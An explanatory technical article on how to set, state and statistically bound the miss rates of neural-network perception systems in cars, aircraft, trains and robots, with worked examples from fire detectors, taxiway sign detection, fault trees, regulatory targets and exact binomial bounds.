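# Statistical Guarantees on the Miss Rates of Safety-Critical Perception Systems

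## What a guaranteed miss rate says and does not say

A perception system turns data from cameras or other sensors into statements about a machine's surroundings, such as "person ahead" or "runway clear". Cars, trains, aircraft and mobile robots use them, and most current systems rely on neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. The most dangerous error is a miss, in which a hazard is present and within the required range but the system does not report it in time. A false alarm is a report of a hazard that is not there. The miss rate is the probability of a miss per stated unit, such as an image or an hour.

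Engineers cannot determine a neural network's miss rate from its design, so they estimate it from tests. They can then responsibly claim a statistical guarantee, which consists of an upper limit on the miss rate, a level of confidence in that limit, and the assumptions under which both hold.

### From image to alarm

A camera-based fire alarm is a simple example of a detector. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) evaluates two small public networks, YOLOv8n and YOLOv5s, on 4,306 images, some with fire or smoke and some without. Each network draws boxes around regions that resemble fire or smoke and gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1. A rule then reduces the box scores to one score for the whole image, most simply by taking the highest. The alarm sounds if the image score reaches a fixed threshold. The detector consists of the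 network and its threshold together, because both determine which images raise an alarm.

| Network | Threshold | Misses per 100 images with fire or smoke | False alarms per 100 images without |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.25 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| YOLOv8n | 0.50 | 17.3 | 0.7 |
| YOLOv5s | 0.25 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| YOLOv5s | 0.50 | 8.4 | 0.9 |

Raising the threshold on YOLOv8n from 0.25 to 0.5 cuts false alarms by about 70% but quadruples misses. A miss rate quoted without its false alarm rate is therefore of little use, because a detector that raises an alarm on every image never misses. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) set thresholds so that a larger network would miss at most a fifth of the objects in road images. The resulting false alarms per image ranged from 1.6 in one weather condition to 117 in one group of night scenes.

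A threshold of 0.5 does not mean "more likely than not", since the table shows one network missing twice as many fires as the other at that threshold. The miss rate also depends on the rule that combines the boxes. When Sandireddy let the scores of the three strongest boxes add up, YOLOv8n's misses at 0.5 fell from 17.3% to 7.6%, with no change to the network. *SAFARI* (2026), on a robotic inspection system, notes that its own detector's confidence scores do not contain an estimate of the miss rate, and the same is true of confidence scores in general. Scores belong to boxes, so a hazard that the network overlooks altogether has no box to score. Some of Sandireddy's fire and smoke images scored 0.00, and the only threshold that would catch them would sound the alarm for every image.

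### Why average precision is not a miss rate

Published comparisons of detectors mostly report average precision (AP), or its mean over several classes of object (mAP). Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2023), in *Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection From a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, set out the calculation. At a given threshold, precision P is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall R is the share of real objects that the detector reports. The miss rate per object is therefore 1 − R. The evaluator moves the threshold through its range, notes P and R at each step n, and computes

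AP = Σₙ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) Pₙ.

Average precision (AP) sums over all score thresholds, while a deployed system uses only one. If every score a network produces were halved, the boxes would keep their order, so the pairs of precision and recall would stay the same, and so would AP. But a detector with its threshold at 0.5 would then report only the boxes that originally scored 1.0, which is almost none of them.

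Sandireddy's two networks show a milder form of the same thing. Their mAP values of 0.746 and 0.771 look close, but their miss rates at 0.5 are 17.3% and 8.4%. AP can also make a detector look worse than it is, because a slightly misplaced box lowers AP but still sets off the alarm. A randomly chosen fire or smoke image outscored a randomly chosen clean one more than 99% of the time, even though an mAP near 0.75 might suggest that a quarter of fires go unnoticed.

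AP also counts every object equally, so a car driving away from the vehicle matters as much as one on a collision course. Few readers would defend equal weights, though the choice of weights is debatable. Ceccarelli and Montecchi weighted each object by its distance, how close it would pass and how soon, then re-ranked nine car detectors under 1,500 settings of those weights. The ranking differed from the AP ranking in 567 settings when a detection had to lie within 0.5 m of the true position, and in 1,425 when it had to lie within 4 m.

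A score with "miss rate" in its name may not be a miss rate. The standard score in pedestrian detection, the log-average miss rate, is a geometric mean of the miss rates at nine thresholds. Researchers usually compute it on a subset of pedestrians. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* that this subset can leave out a person standing directly in front of the car.

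### The parts of a guarantee

A claim about a miss rate might read "at most 1 miss in 1,000 encounters in this operating domain, with 95% confidence". An encounter is one approach to one hazard, which is usually visible in many successive images. The operating domain is the set of conditions in which the system is allowed to operate. The claim has five parts: an event (a miss), a unit (an encounter), a population (encounters in the operating domain), a bound (1 in 1,000) and a confidence level (95%).

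The definition of a miss has to include the kind of hazard, the range and the deadline. Feifel and colleagues calculate that a car at 30 km/h needs about 22 m for an automatic emergency stop, measured from its rear axle. If the claim omits the range, a tester can count a pedestrian detected at 8 m as a success.

A miss rate can mislead badly if its unit is left out. A camera that takes ten images a second delivers 36,000 in an hour. At one miss per 1,000 images, an hour with hazards constantly in view contains about 36 missed images. If the misses are isolated, they may do no harm, because the next image arrives a tenth of a second later. If they are consecutive, the system reports nothing for 3.6 seconds. The rate per encounter differs between these cases even though the rate per image is the same. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) found this gap in an earlier template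 for safety arguments. One sample claim in the template limited crashes per million miles, with 95% confidence, and another stated that a network identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them, but nothing connected the second claim to the first. By contrast, a requirement in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) specifies both the event and the unit by limiting the average probability of not detecting a No Entry sign per taxi operation of an aircraft. A requirement needs no confidence level, but a test report that claims to meet it does.

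A guaranteed miss rate is an average over a population of encounters, so it depends on how common each condition is in that population. Sandireddy chose thresholds for a miss rate of 5% over all images with fire or smoke, and both networks met it. However, they missed 8.2% and 8.6% of the images with smoke alone, and met the target only because they missed fewer of the easier images. This is a problem for early warning, since faint smoke often comes first. The miss rate can also change when the population does. In the road images of Taylor and colleagues, a threshold chosen on clear days to miss at most 20% of objects missed 28% to 36% at night.

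The bound on the miss rate and the confidence level make sense only as a pair. Suppose a tester runs 100 independent encounters and sees no misses. A detector that misses 1 encounter in 100 on average would produce the same result 37% of the time. The result supports a bound of 3 in 100 with 95% confidence, but it also supports a bound of 1 in 1,000 with about 10% confidence. A seller who omits the confidence level can therefore quote almost any bound.

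### Two probabilities that readers confuse

The tolerated failure probability, ε, is 1 in 1,000 per encounter in this example. δ is the probability that the procedure yields a bound below the true miss rate because the test data are unrepresentative by chance. Here δ is 5%, so the confidence, 1 − δ, is 95%. This is the confidence in the bound, not the share of hazards the detector catches.

The risks ε and δ arise at different times. The risk ε applies to every encounter, so a fleet that meets 100,000 hazards a year under a valid bound would have at most 100 misses a year on average. The risk δ arises only once, when the tester collects the data. If 100 manufacturers each ran their own test with the same sound method, at least 95 on average would obtain a true bound. A manufacturer with a false bound would not know it, and more driving would not average out the error, because all its vehicles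 would have the same detector with the same excessive miss rate.

Some guarantees combine the two limits into one. Sandireddy's method sets the threshold using a calibration set, which is labelled data not used in training, and limits the probability of a miss averaged over all the calibration sets that could have been drawn. Over 200 random splits of the data, the average miss rate stayed within the target, but individual results varied by about one percentage point, so a single split could exceed it. This matters because a manufacturer has only one calibration set. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes the stricter alternative, which keeps δ as a separate limit on the chance of drawing a bad set and requires a slightly more cautious threshold.

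*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) gives a guarantee with both layers for a four-legged robot that walks among furniture. The method enlarges every predicted box by a fixed margin, chosen using a calibration set of about 400 environments.

- The event is that part of an obstacle lies outside the enlarged boxes, as predicted from at least one position in the environment.
- The unit is the environment, such as a room, so a thousand good images do not make up for one bad viewpoint.
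- The population is the distribution from which the calibration environments came, with obstacles that stand still.
- The bound is an ε that the user chooses, and 1 − δ is 99%.

The guarantee includes the phrase "at least one position" because larger boxes make the robot take different routes with different views, so a miss rate measured along the old routes would no longer apply. In 100 new simulated environments, the miss rate stayed below ε at every setting, while a variant that averaged over positions exceeded its limit every time. In practice, the method checks a fixed sample of positions, and the guarantee applies only to a planner that keeps to them.

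Specialists mix up the layers too. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, name three recent works on control systems that used conformal prediction to certify safety. Conformal prediction uses calibration data to produce a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a stated probability. When the only answers are "safe" and "unsafe", the method sometimes returns both, which cannot be wrong. Because the stated confidence applies to the sets of answers, the method can reach it by returning both often enough, even if the system fails more often than the claimed limit. To bound a failure probability, Coppola and Mazo recommend the older confidence intervals for a proportion.

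### What the test data must be like

All these guarantees assume something about how the test cases relate to each other and to future cases. Test cases are independent if, for a given miss rate, knowing the outcome of one does not help predict the outcome of another. Approaches to two different pedestrians in different towns and months are nearly independent, but consecutive images of the same pedestrian are not.

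Exchangeability is a weaker condition. Calibration cases and future cases are exchangeable if shuffling them all would not change their joint distribution. Cards dealt from a well-mixed pack are exchangeable because no position in the deal is special, but they are not independent, since each card dealt changes what remains. Exchangeability is enough for a guarantee that holds on average over calibration sets, but Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates point out that it is not enough for a guarantee with a separate δ. The cards show why, since once all but one have been dealt, the last is certain, and the chance that it is a bad one is either 0 or 1, whatever the target ε.

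Sandireddy split the images into calibration and evaluation sets at random, which made them exchangeable. The good agreement with the targets therefore confirms the method, but it does not show what happens after a change of camera or season. Exchangeability often fails on the road. Weather lasts for minutes or hours, as Taylor and colleagues note, so the next image is not a random draw from all weather conditions.

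A context is a set of conditions, such as night fog at one level crossing, that persists through an encounter and affects all its images. Contexts are the main reason images are not independent. For the mobile robot in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026), a region that is hard to detect now will probably be hard to detect a moment later, and the paper treats this dependence as the central difficulty of its guarantee. It sets aside a share γ of the tolerated failure probability for the worst contexts, an idea related to value-at-risk in finance.

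Their guarantee also uses a detection function, which gives the probability of detecting a hazard in one new measurement based on the hazard's location, or more simply its distance or size. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025), on collision avoidance for drones, gives one point on such a curve: a 95% probability of a track at an apparent size of 14 pixels, which corresponds to a distance of 287 m for one six-rotor drone. A curve applies only to conditions like those it was derived from. *SAFARI* compared measured detection rates with a geometric model and found that they depended on transparency, background contrast, lighting and lens flare as well as size.

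### Statistical bounds and formal proofs

"Guarantee" also has a quite different meaning in this field. Formal verification proves mathematically that a network has a certain property, usually local robustness. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) defines a network f as locally robust at an image x if f gives the same answer for x and every image x₀ with ‖x₀ − x‖ ≤ r, where r is a small radius. Under the distance measure used there, no change of up to r in each pixel can alter the answer.

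Such a proof involves no sampling and has no δ, but it covers only the neighbourhood of one image. It also shows only that the network's output is stable there, not that it is correct. A network that misses a truck on the runway, and also misses it in every slightly brighter version of the image, is locally robust there. Proofs for 1,000 test images would still not show how often the next image falls inside one of those neighbourhoods. Thick fog, for example, changes a clear image too much for it to stay inside its neighbourhood.

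Proofs of this kind can nonetheless expose weaknesses that testing might miss. *VerifIoU* (2024) analysed a small network that locates the runway during a landing approach and found that its output became unstable under a very slight change in brightness when the aircraft was too far away. In practice, network size limits the use of these proofs. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024), which applied verification to an Airbus prototype, describes the limited scalability of current techniques as a significant challenge.

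The two kinds of guarantee can also work together. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* describes how Sayan Mitra, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, and colleagues use "perception contracts" to prove that a vehicle stays safe as long as the error of its perception system remains within a certain band. Similarly, a driver whose speedometer is never off by more than 5 mph can avoid speeding by keeping the reading at least 5 mph under the limit. A statistical test must then check whether a given network stays within the band, and the ε and δ of that test limit the strength of the safety guarantee.

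## Setting the tolerable miss rate

The tolerated failure probability, ε, is a safety decision, and a test can only show whether a detector meets it. To set ε, engineers first identify the hazard and judge how bad the outcome of a miss could be. Their sector's rules then give a tolerable rate for an outcome of that severity, usually per hour. Engineers assign perception only a share of that rate because other things can also go wrong. Finally, they convert the share into a miss rate per encounter and, if the system combines several images, into a miss rate per image.

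### A sign detector for taxiing aircraft

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, by Ganesh Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center and the contractor KBR, applies this approach to one aircraft system. A forward-facing camera films the taxiway, and a neural network searches each image for No Entry signs. When the system confirms a sign, it alerts the crew that a restricted area is close.

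The harm is an aircraft entering a taxiway against the traffic or straying onto a road. Pai keeps the "minor" severity rating from an earlier safety assessment because pilots already look out for the signs and the alert only backs them up. Under US guidance, the tolerable rate for a minor failure is 10⁻³ per flight hour. This rating affects the result more than any later step. For large aircraft, the usual limits are 10⁻⁷ for hazardous failures and 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic ones, so a system that replaced the pilot's lookout could face a far stricter target. The rating also depends on the pilot and the camera rarely failing together, but fog can hide a sign from both.

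A fault tree divides the tolerable rate among the possible causes. It places the unwanted event at the top and branches down to the failures that could produce it. If any one of several rare failures is enough to cause the event, their probabilities add. If several independent failures must coincide, their probabilities multiply. The alert can fail because of the cockpit display, the braking controller, other hardware or the sign detector. Because the system has no backup channel, any one of these failures is enough, so their combined probability must stay within the tolerable rate. Adding a second detector would allow each detector a considerably higher miss rate. If two detectors each missed 1.4% of signs and their errors were independent, both would miss the same sign only about 2 times in 10,000.

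In this tree, missed signs may cause at most 4 × 10⁻⁴ failures per flight, a tenth of the overall limit of 4 × 10⁻³ for the assumed four-hour flight. An aircraft passes two signs per flight on average, which gives ε = 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, or one missed sign in 5,000. Pai states this figure per taxi operation in some places and per flight in others. With two signs per flight, those units differ by a factor of two.

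Giving the detector a probability at all departs from aviation practice. Engineers normally assign failure probabilities only to hardware. For software they demand a development process whose rigour increases with the severity of a failure. A trained network is also deterministic, since the same image always produces the same answer. But chance determines which images the camera delivers, so Pai defines the network's failure probability as the total probability of the images it gets wrong:

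P(failure) = Σₓ 1[f(x) is wrong] · Pr(x)

Here Pr(x) is the probability that the camera delivers image x, and the bracket equals 1 if the network's answer f(x) is wrong and 0 otherwise. The probability of a wrong answer, like any miss rate, therefore depends on the operating domain as well as the network.

### From signs to images

The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 m/s, and the system has to start detecting signs from 85 m away. If the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, the aircraft travels 46 m before braking, and braking at 6 m/s² takes another 20 m. That leaves 19 m, or about 1.2 seconds, for detection. The system processes 12 images in this window and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6.

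A miss therefore means that the network overlooks the sign in 7 or more of the 12 images. If it overlooks the sign in each image with probability p, independently of the others, the miss rate per sign is

P(miss) = Σᵢ₌₇¹² C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. At p = 0.1 the first term is 792 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.59, or about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. The other terms bring the sum to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit. The limit itself corresponds to p = 0.124. Pai requires a per-image miss rate of at most 0.1, and the gap between the two figures also determines how many test images are necessary.

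The answer depends heavily on the confirmation rule:

| Hits required out of 12 | Miss rate per sign if p = 0.1 | Highest p that meets 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.23 |
| 5 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.17 |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.12 |
| 7 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.08 |
| 8 | 4.3 × 10⁻³ | 0.05 |

Requiring 7 hits instead of 6 raises the miss rate elevenfold, above the limit. The earlier assessment of the same system required 5 hits and allowed p = 0.19, but it used a cruder formula. The binomial sum gives a miss rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴ for that combination, twice the limit.

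Requiring fewer hits leads to more false alarms. If the network also reported a sign in a tenth of the images that contain none, the system would confirm a non-existent sign in 2.6% of 12-image sequences with the 4-hit rule, but in only 0.05% with the 6-hit rule. Pai leaves false alarms to future work and concedes that ignoring them makes the requirements too optimistic.

The formula allows the network to miss the sign in a tenth of images while the system misses only one sign in 20,000, mainly because it assumes that misses are independent. Under the same formula, even a limit 10,000 times stricter would only require p to fall to about 0.03.

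Pai accepts that successive images of one sign are not independent, but assumes independence when setting the requirements. Verification can't rely on that assumption and has to use realistic image sequences. Pai defends the assumption by arguing that random errors lie between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst, one that is always wrong, so requirements based on them are a tolerable minimum. This argument is weak for the per-image requirement. If the 12 images of a sign all succeeded or failed together, a network could meet the per-image requirement of 0.1 and still miss one sign in ten, 500 times the per-sign limit. The per-image requirement is useful as a design goal, but testers have to check the per-sign requirement directly because it is the one that protects the aircraft.

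### Counting only the dangerous misses

This calculation counts every missed sign equally. A requirement that counted every missed car equally would be either needlessly strict for cars parked on the far side of the road or too lenient for a stationary car in the vehicle's own lane.

Salay and colleagues define dangerous misses through "hazardous misperception patterns". Each pattern combines a driving situation with a sequence of perception errors that could cause a crash in it. The tolerated crash probability becomes a risk budget, which the patterns share:

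P(crash from perception errors) ≤ Σᵢ P(situation i) × P(errors | situation i) × P(crash | both) + remainder

The remainder covers situations that nobody listed. The paper suggests it could be based on a US catalogue of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. The remaining 0.6% is a fair allowance only if automated cars crash in the same ways as human drivers, which is doubtful.

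In the worked example, a car approaches a stationary car at up to 40 km/h. Its detector uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, at ten scans a second. The team used physics and simulation to find that the shortest dangerous interruption of braking lasts 0.48 seconds, or about 5 scans. The tracking software keeps tracking a detected car until the detector has missed it in 9 consecutive scans. A dangerous pattern therefore includes at least 14 missed scans, out of at most 55 during the approach. Only misses of the car directly ahead count.

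On recordings from Karlsruhe, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary scans and in 4.5% of 67 scans of crowded scenes. To allow for sampling error, the team used upper limits of 6.7% and 11.0%. Treating scans as independent, they obtained miss rates per approach of 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ in ordinary scenes and 2.06 × 10⁻³ in crowded ones, and a weighted total of about 10⁻⁴. Crowded scenes make up at most 4.3% of driving, and the detector did slightly better in them, but they account for 89% of this total because 67 scans are too few for a tight limit. If the team had measured the same rate on 1,479 crowded scans, the total would be about nine times lower, so the developers would gain more from collecting data than from improving the network.

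The final bound on crashes is a probability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per scan. At 36,000 scans an hour, this amounts to one crash every 125 hours. The example assumes a stationary car every 500 m, so a car travelling at 40 km/h makes 80 approaches an hour. Some of the assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, such as a stationary car at every intersection and a crash after every dangerous pattern, but the assumption that scans are independent is optimistic. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that it fails for unusual-looking cars, which the detector is likely to miss repeatedly.

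What counts as a dangerous miss also depends on the rest of the vehicle. If the tracking software stopped tracking a car after 5 missed scans instead of 9, 10 missed scans would be enough for a dangerous pattern. In ordinary scenes, the calculated miss rate would rise from about 1 in 87,000 approaches to 1 in 300, with no change to the detector. A software update elsewhere in the vehicle can therefore invalidate a miss rate requirement.

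A more general approach is to ask whether a miss makes the vehicle's planned path unsafe. Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, do this while the vehicle is driving. Suppose the radar reports an obstacle that the camera software has missed. Their method constructs an alternative scene that includes the obstacle, predicts how other road users will move, and calculates the risk of the planned path in both scenes. It then estimates

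P(B > θ | A ≤ θ),

where A is the risk in the scene as the vehicle perceived it, B is the risk in the alternative scene, and θ is the highest acceptable risk. A high value means that the plan looks safe only because of the miss. In 100 simulated failure scenarios, the method scored twice as high as the best existing one on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall.

Engineers could apply the same comparison to recorded drives to decide which misses count towards ε. During driving, the method depends on at least one sensor registering the obstacle, but human labels can supply the obstacles that every sensor missed in recorded data.

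The chosen definition should be written down before anyone assesses the detector. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, asked participants to rate a simulated person detector on railway image sequences. They were told explicitly that the system could not judge danger and only had to find people. Even so, their ratings depended most on where the missed people were in relation to the tracks. Caring more about a person on the tracks is sensible, but an overall rating of this kind mixes the detector's performance with the danger of the scene, and nobody can separate the two afterwards.

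### Targets and evidence in four sectors

Each sector has numerical targets, but they cover different things.

| Sector | Typical targets | Main form of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 10⁻³ per flight hour for minor failures, down to 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic ones | Failure probabilities for hardware, a controlled development process for software |
| Rail (EU) | 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁹ per operating hour where a technical failure could directly cause a fatal accident | Codes of practice, comparison with an accepted system, or an explicit risk estimate |
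| Road vehicles | Below 10⁻⁸ hardware failures per hour at the highest integrity level of ISO 26262 | A safety argument with a target that the manufacturer chooses and justifies |
| Machinery | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour at performance level d of ISO 13849-1 | Failure calculations for the control system, detection tests with standard objects |

The road and machinery figures cover equipment breakdowns. A camera system can meet them even if its network, working as designed, misses one person in a hundred, so a quoted performance level gives no information about the miss rate. If a regulator applied a limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour to misses, a mobile robot that met ten people an hour could miss at most one person in 10 million encounters.

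Aviation authorities are trying to close this gap, but their rules for machine learning are unfinished. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) expects evidence about an AI system to be clearly linked to the aircraft's safety assessment. It publishes its guidance as concept papers. According to Pai, Issue 2, published in March 2024, proposes to relate safety targets to a network's performance measures but does not explain how to derive one from the other. EASA published Proposed Issue 03, the last concept paper in its current plan, on 3 June 2026 and opened it for ten weeks of comment.

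The binding rules are at an earlier stage. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the framework to each area of aviation. In September 2026 the agency was still moving towards such requirements, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), and EASA's list of recent publications that month did not include the second proposal.

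The main industry standard is late as well. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International (G-34) and EUROCAE (WG-114), is writing it as ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025, when SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming for publication in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft due for publication on 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027.

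None of the published standards for road vehicles prescribes a miss rate. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without any fault, such as a working camera system failing to recognise a pedestrian. The manufacturer has to set and justify its own acceptance criterion. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance on AI components. UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) sets out what should go into the safety case for an autonomous product, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. Standards bodies revise these documents every few years, so a claim of conformity should name the edition.

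The IEC 61496 series covers devices that machines use to detect people, such as light curtains and laser scanners. Manufacturers demonstrate detection with test pieces, which are objects of a specified size and surface. These tests work for a scanner because its response depends on simple physical properties. They are much weaker evidence for a neural network, which could detect a test cylinder every time and still miss a crouching worker. IEC TS 62998-1, from 2019, covers a wider range of sensors for protecting people and addresses the conditions of use more fully.

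### Is human performance the right yardstick?

Where the rules set no maximum miss rate, many developers use human driving as the benchmark. A German government ethics commission similarly said in 2017 that licensing automated vehicles is justifiable only if they promise less harm than human driving. Turning this principle into a miss rate involves several debatable choices.

*MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle et al., 2022) starts from the 19,980 accidents with severe or fatal injuries on German motorways in 2019, which is one per 130,000 hours of driving at an average speed of 100 km/h. It suggests that automated vehicles should be 10 to 100 times better, which means at least a million hours between such accidents. A perception miss causes a collision only in certain situations, such as closing in on a slower car, and drone recordings of traffic indicate that these make up about 20% of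 motorway driving. If misses are no more common in those situations than elsewhere, a system can have at most one potentially severe miss every 200,000 hours and still meet the million-hour target.

The team then tested a lidar detector on 1.4 hours of recorded driving and found three severe misses, which lasted 17 scans in total. They counted each scan as a separate miss and calculated 0.4 hours between severe collisions. Counting three misses instead of 17 would give a little over 2 hours. The detector was academic, and a commercial vehicle would combine several sensors, but both figures are still far short of 200,000 hours between severe misses.

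Lala (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, instead derives a target from the rate of driving deaths in the United States, 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. With 10 safety-critical perception decisions an hour, a system that matched human drivers could wrongly dismiss a hazard in one of every 18 million decisions. In difficult conditions, with 100 decisions an hour, the figure is one in 180 million. Attributing every death to a perception error makes the target too lenient, while treating every such error as fatal makes it too strict. Lala writes that a miss rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 is considered excellent for most machine learning systems.

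"As good as a human" can therefore mean very different miss rates, depending on the harm, the road and the number of decisions. The human average also includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so a system could match it and still be worse than an attentive driver.

European rail law provides a basis for judging a new system against human performance. Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, explain that EU Regulation 402/2013 lets an applicant compare a new system with a reference system that has proved acceptably safe in use, and argue that a human driver can be that reference. The new system and the reference must have similar functions and interfaces and work in similar conditions. Specialists regard a colour camera and the human eye as similar enough, but a system with a different kind of sensor would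 need another route to approval and would have to be at least as safe.

Tagiew and Balaji collected measurements of the distance at which people detect objects on the track:

| Object and conditions | Distance at detection | Source of data |
|---|---|---|
| Person in a safety jacket, by day | 400 m (median) | German field experiments |
| Person, by day | 240 m (median) | German field experiments |
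| Person, with or without safety jacket, at night | under 60 m (median) | German field experiments |
| Adult-sized target, clear conditions | 323 m (mean), range 147–600 m | Russian field experiments |
| Child-sized target, clear conditions | 186 m (mean), range 106–320 m | Russian field experiments |
| Fallen rock, 20–120 km/h | 30 m (median), range 7–100 m | Japanese accident statistics |

These distances are often too short to stop a train. At 100 km/h, a train that brakes at 1 m/s² needs about 390 m to stop. Accident data from one European region suggest that drivers can avoid only 28% of collisions in good visibility (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%) and 12% in all conditions.

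Critics can fairly call human performance a very low bar, since a driverless train could fail to prevent most collisions and still meet it. The best reply is that the figures largely reflect braking distance, which would limit a machine just as much. On that view, the fair comparison is the distance at which each can detect an obstacle. This tests perception better, but it would still allow a driverless train to be nearly blind at night because drivers are. If a sensor with a longer range is available at reasonable cost, human performance is a poor reason not to require it.

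The published distances also do not give a miss rate. A median of 240 m means that half of the detections happened closer to the obstacle than that, but a requirement with a small ε depends on the few that happened closest. The largest new dataset does not fill this gap. It contains 711 reactions by 43 qualified drivers in two simulators, who sounded the horn when they saw an orange or brown cube on or beside the track. The cubes appeared about 800 m ahead, and the longer routes had 5 to 8 of them in roughly half an hour. Real obstacles are much rarer, so drivers in service are probably less alert.

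Neither the project report nor the cleaned data state how many cubes the drivers missed altogether. Tagiew and Balaji suggest deriving that number from the raw recordings or running further experiments. Human error has also been estimated through theoretical analysis, but they describe that method as the least realistic. An applicant can already compare a camera's reaction times with a driver's, but these experiments provide no measured human miss rate to use as ε.

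## Bounding the miss rate from test results

The simplest test presents a finished detector with n independent encounters from its operating domain and counts the misses, k. The observed miss rate, k/n, is the natural estimate of the true rate, but the true rate could easily be higher. Testers therefore also calculate an upper bound, the highest miss rate reasonably compatible with the result.

### The exact bound

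If the true miss rate is p, the probability of seeing k misses or fewer in n encounters is

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ.

This probability falls as p rises, because a worse detector is less likely to produce so few misses. The upper bound is the value of p at which the probability equals δ. This is the exact binomial bound, or Clopper–Pearson bound, and spreadsheets can compute it as the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k.

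Suppose a detector misses 3 hazards in 5,000 encounters. The observed miss rate is 6 × 10⁻⁴, and the upper bound at 95% confidence is 1.55 × 10⁻³, about two and a half times as high. The method gives a bound below the true rate in at most 5% of tests, however small the sample. The textbook shortcut of adding 1.64 standard errors to the observed rate lacks this guarantee. If a test has no misses, the estimated standard error is zero, so the shortcut gives a bound of zero.

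With no misses, the sum has only one term, and the equation becomes (1 − p)ⁿ = δ. The bound is then

p = 1 − δ^(1/n).

For small p this is close to −ln(δ)/n. At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is 2.996, so after n encounters without a miss the bound is about 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three". For 29 hits in 29 trials the exact bound is 0.098, so the result shows at least 90% detection with 95% confidence. For 28 hits in 28 trials the bound is 0.101, which is slightly too high to show this.

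Showing with 95% confidence that the taxiing aircraft's sign detector meets its miss rate limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ requires 14,978 encounters without a miss. Raising the confidence to 99% would increase that number by about half, to 23,024. Making the limit ten times stricter would require about ten times as many encounters.

A test can also allow some misses if it is longer. The table gives the approximate number of encounters for 95% confidence.

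| Misses in the test | Bound of 1 in 10 | Bound of 1 in 1,000 | Bound of 1 in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 3,000 | 15,000 |
| 1 | 46 | 4,740 | 23,700 |
| 2 | 61 | 6,290 | 31,500 |
| 3 | 76 | 7,750 | 38,800 |

The zero-miss test is the shortest, but it rejects many good detectors. A detector with a true miss rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵, one-fifth of the limit, would complete 15,000 encounters without a miss only 55% of the time. It would pass the longer test, which allows up to three misses in 38,800 encounters, 93% of the time. A developer who expects the detector to be only moderately better than the limit should plan for the longer test from the start.

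### Why Hoeffding's inequality needs more data

Many papers on machine learning calculate sample sizes from Hoeffding's inequality instead. For n independent results and a tolerance t, it states that

P(|observed rate − true rate| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²),

so the tester needs n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2t²). *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* applies it to the sign detector's miss rate per image. As a margin of safety, Pai sets the tolerance at 0.012, half the gap between the required 0.1 and the limit of 0.124. With δ = 0.001, the formula requires 26,393 independent images.

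The exact method needs far fewer test images. If the network misses 10% of them, about 6,500 images are enough for a bound of 0.112 at the same δ, and about 1,750 are enough to show that the miss rate is below 0.124.

Hoeffding's inequality needs more images because it holds for any results between 0 and 1, so it must allow for the largest possible variance, which is 0.25, that of a fair coin. At a miss rate of 0.1, the variance of hits and misses is only 0.09. The inequality also covers errors in both directions, although only an underestimate of the miss rate is dangerous. Covering only underestimates reduces the number of images slightly, to about 24,000.

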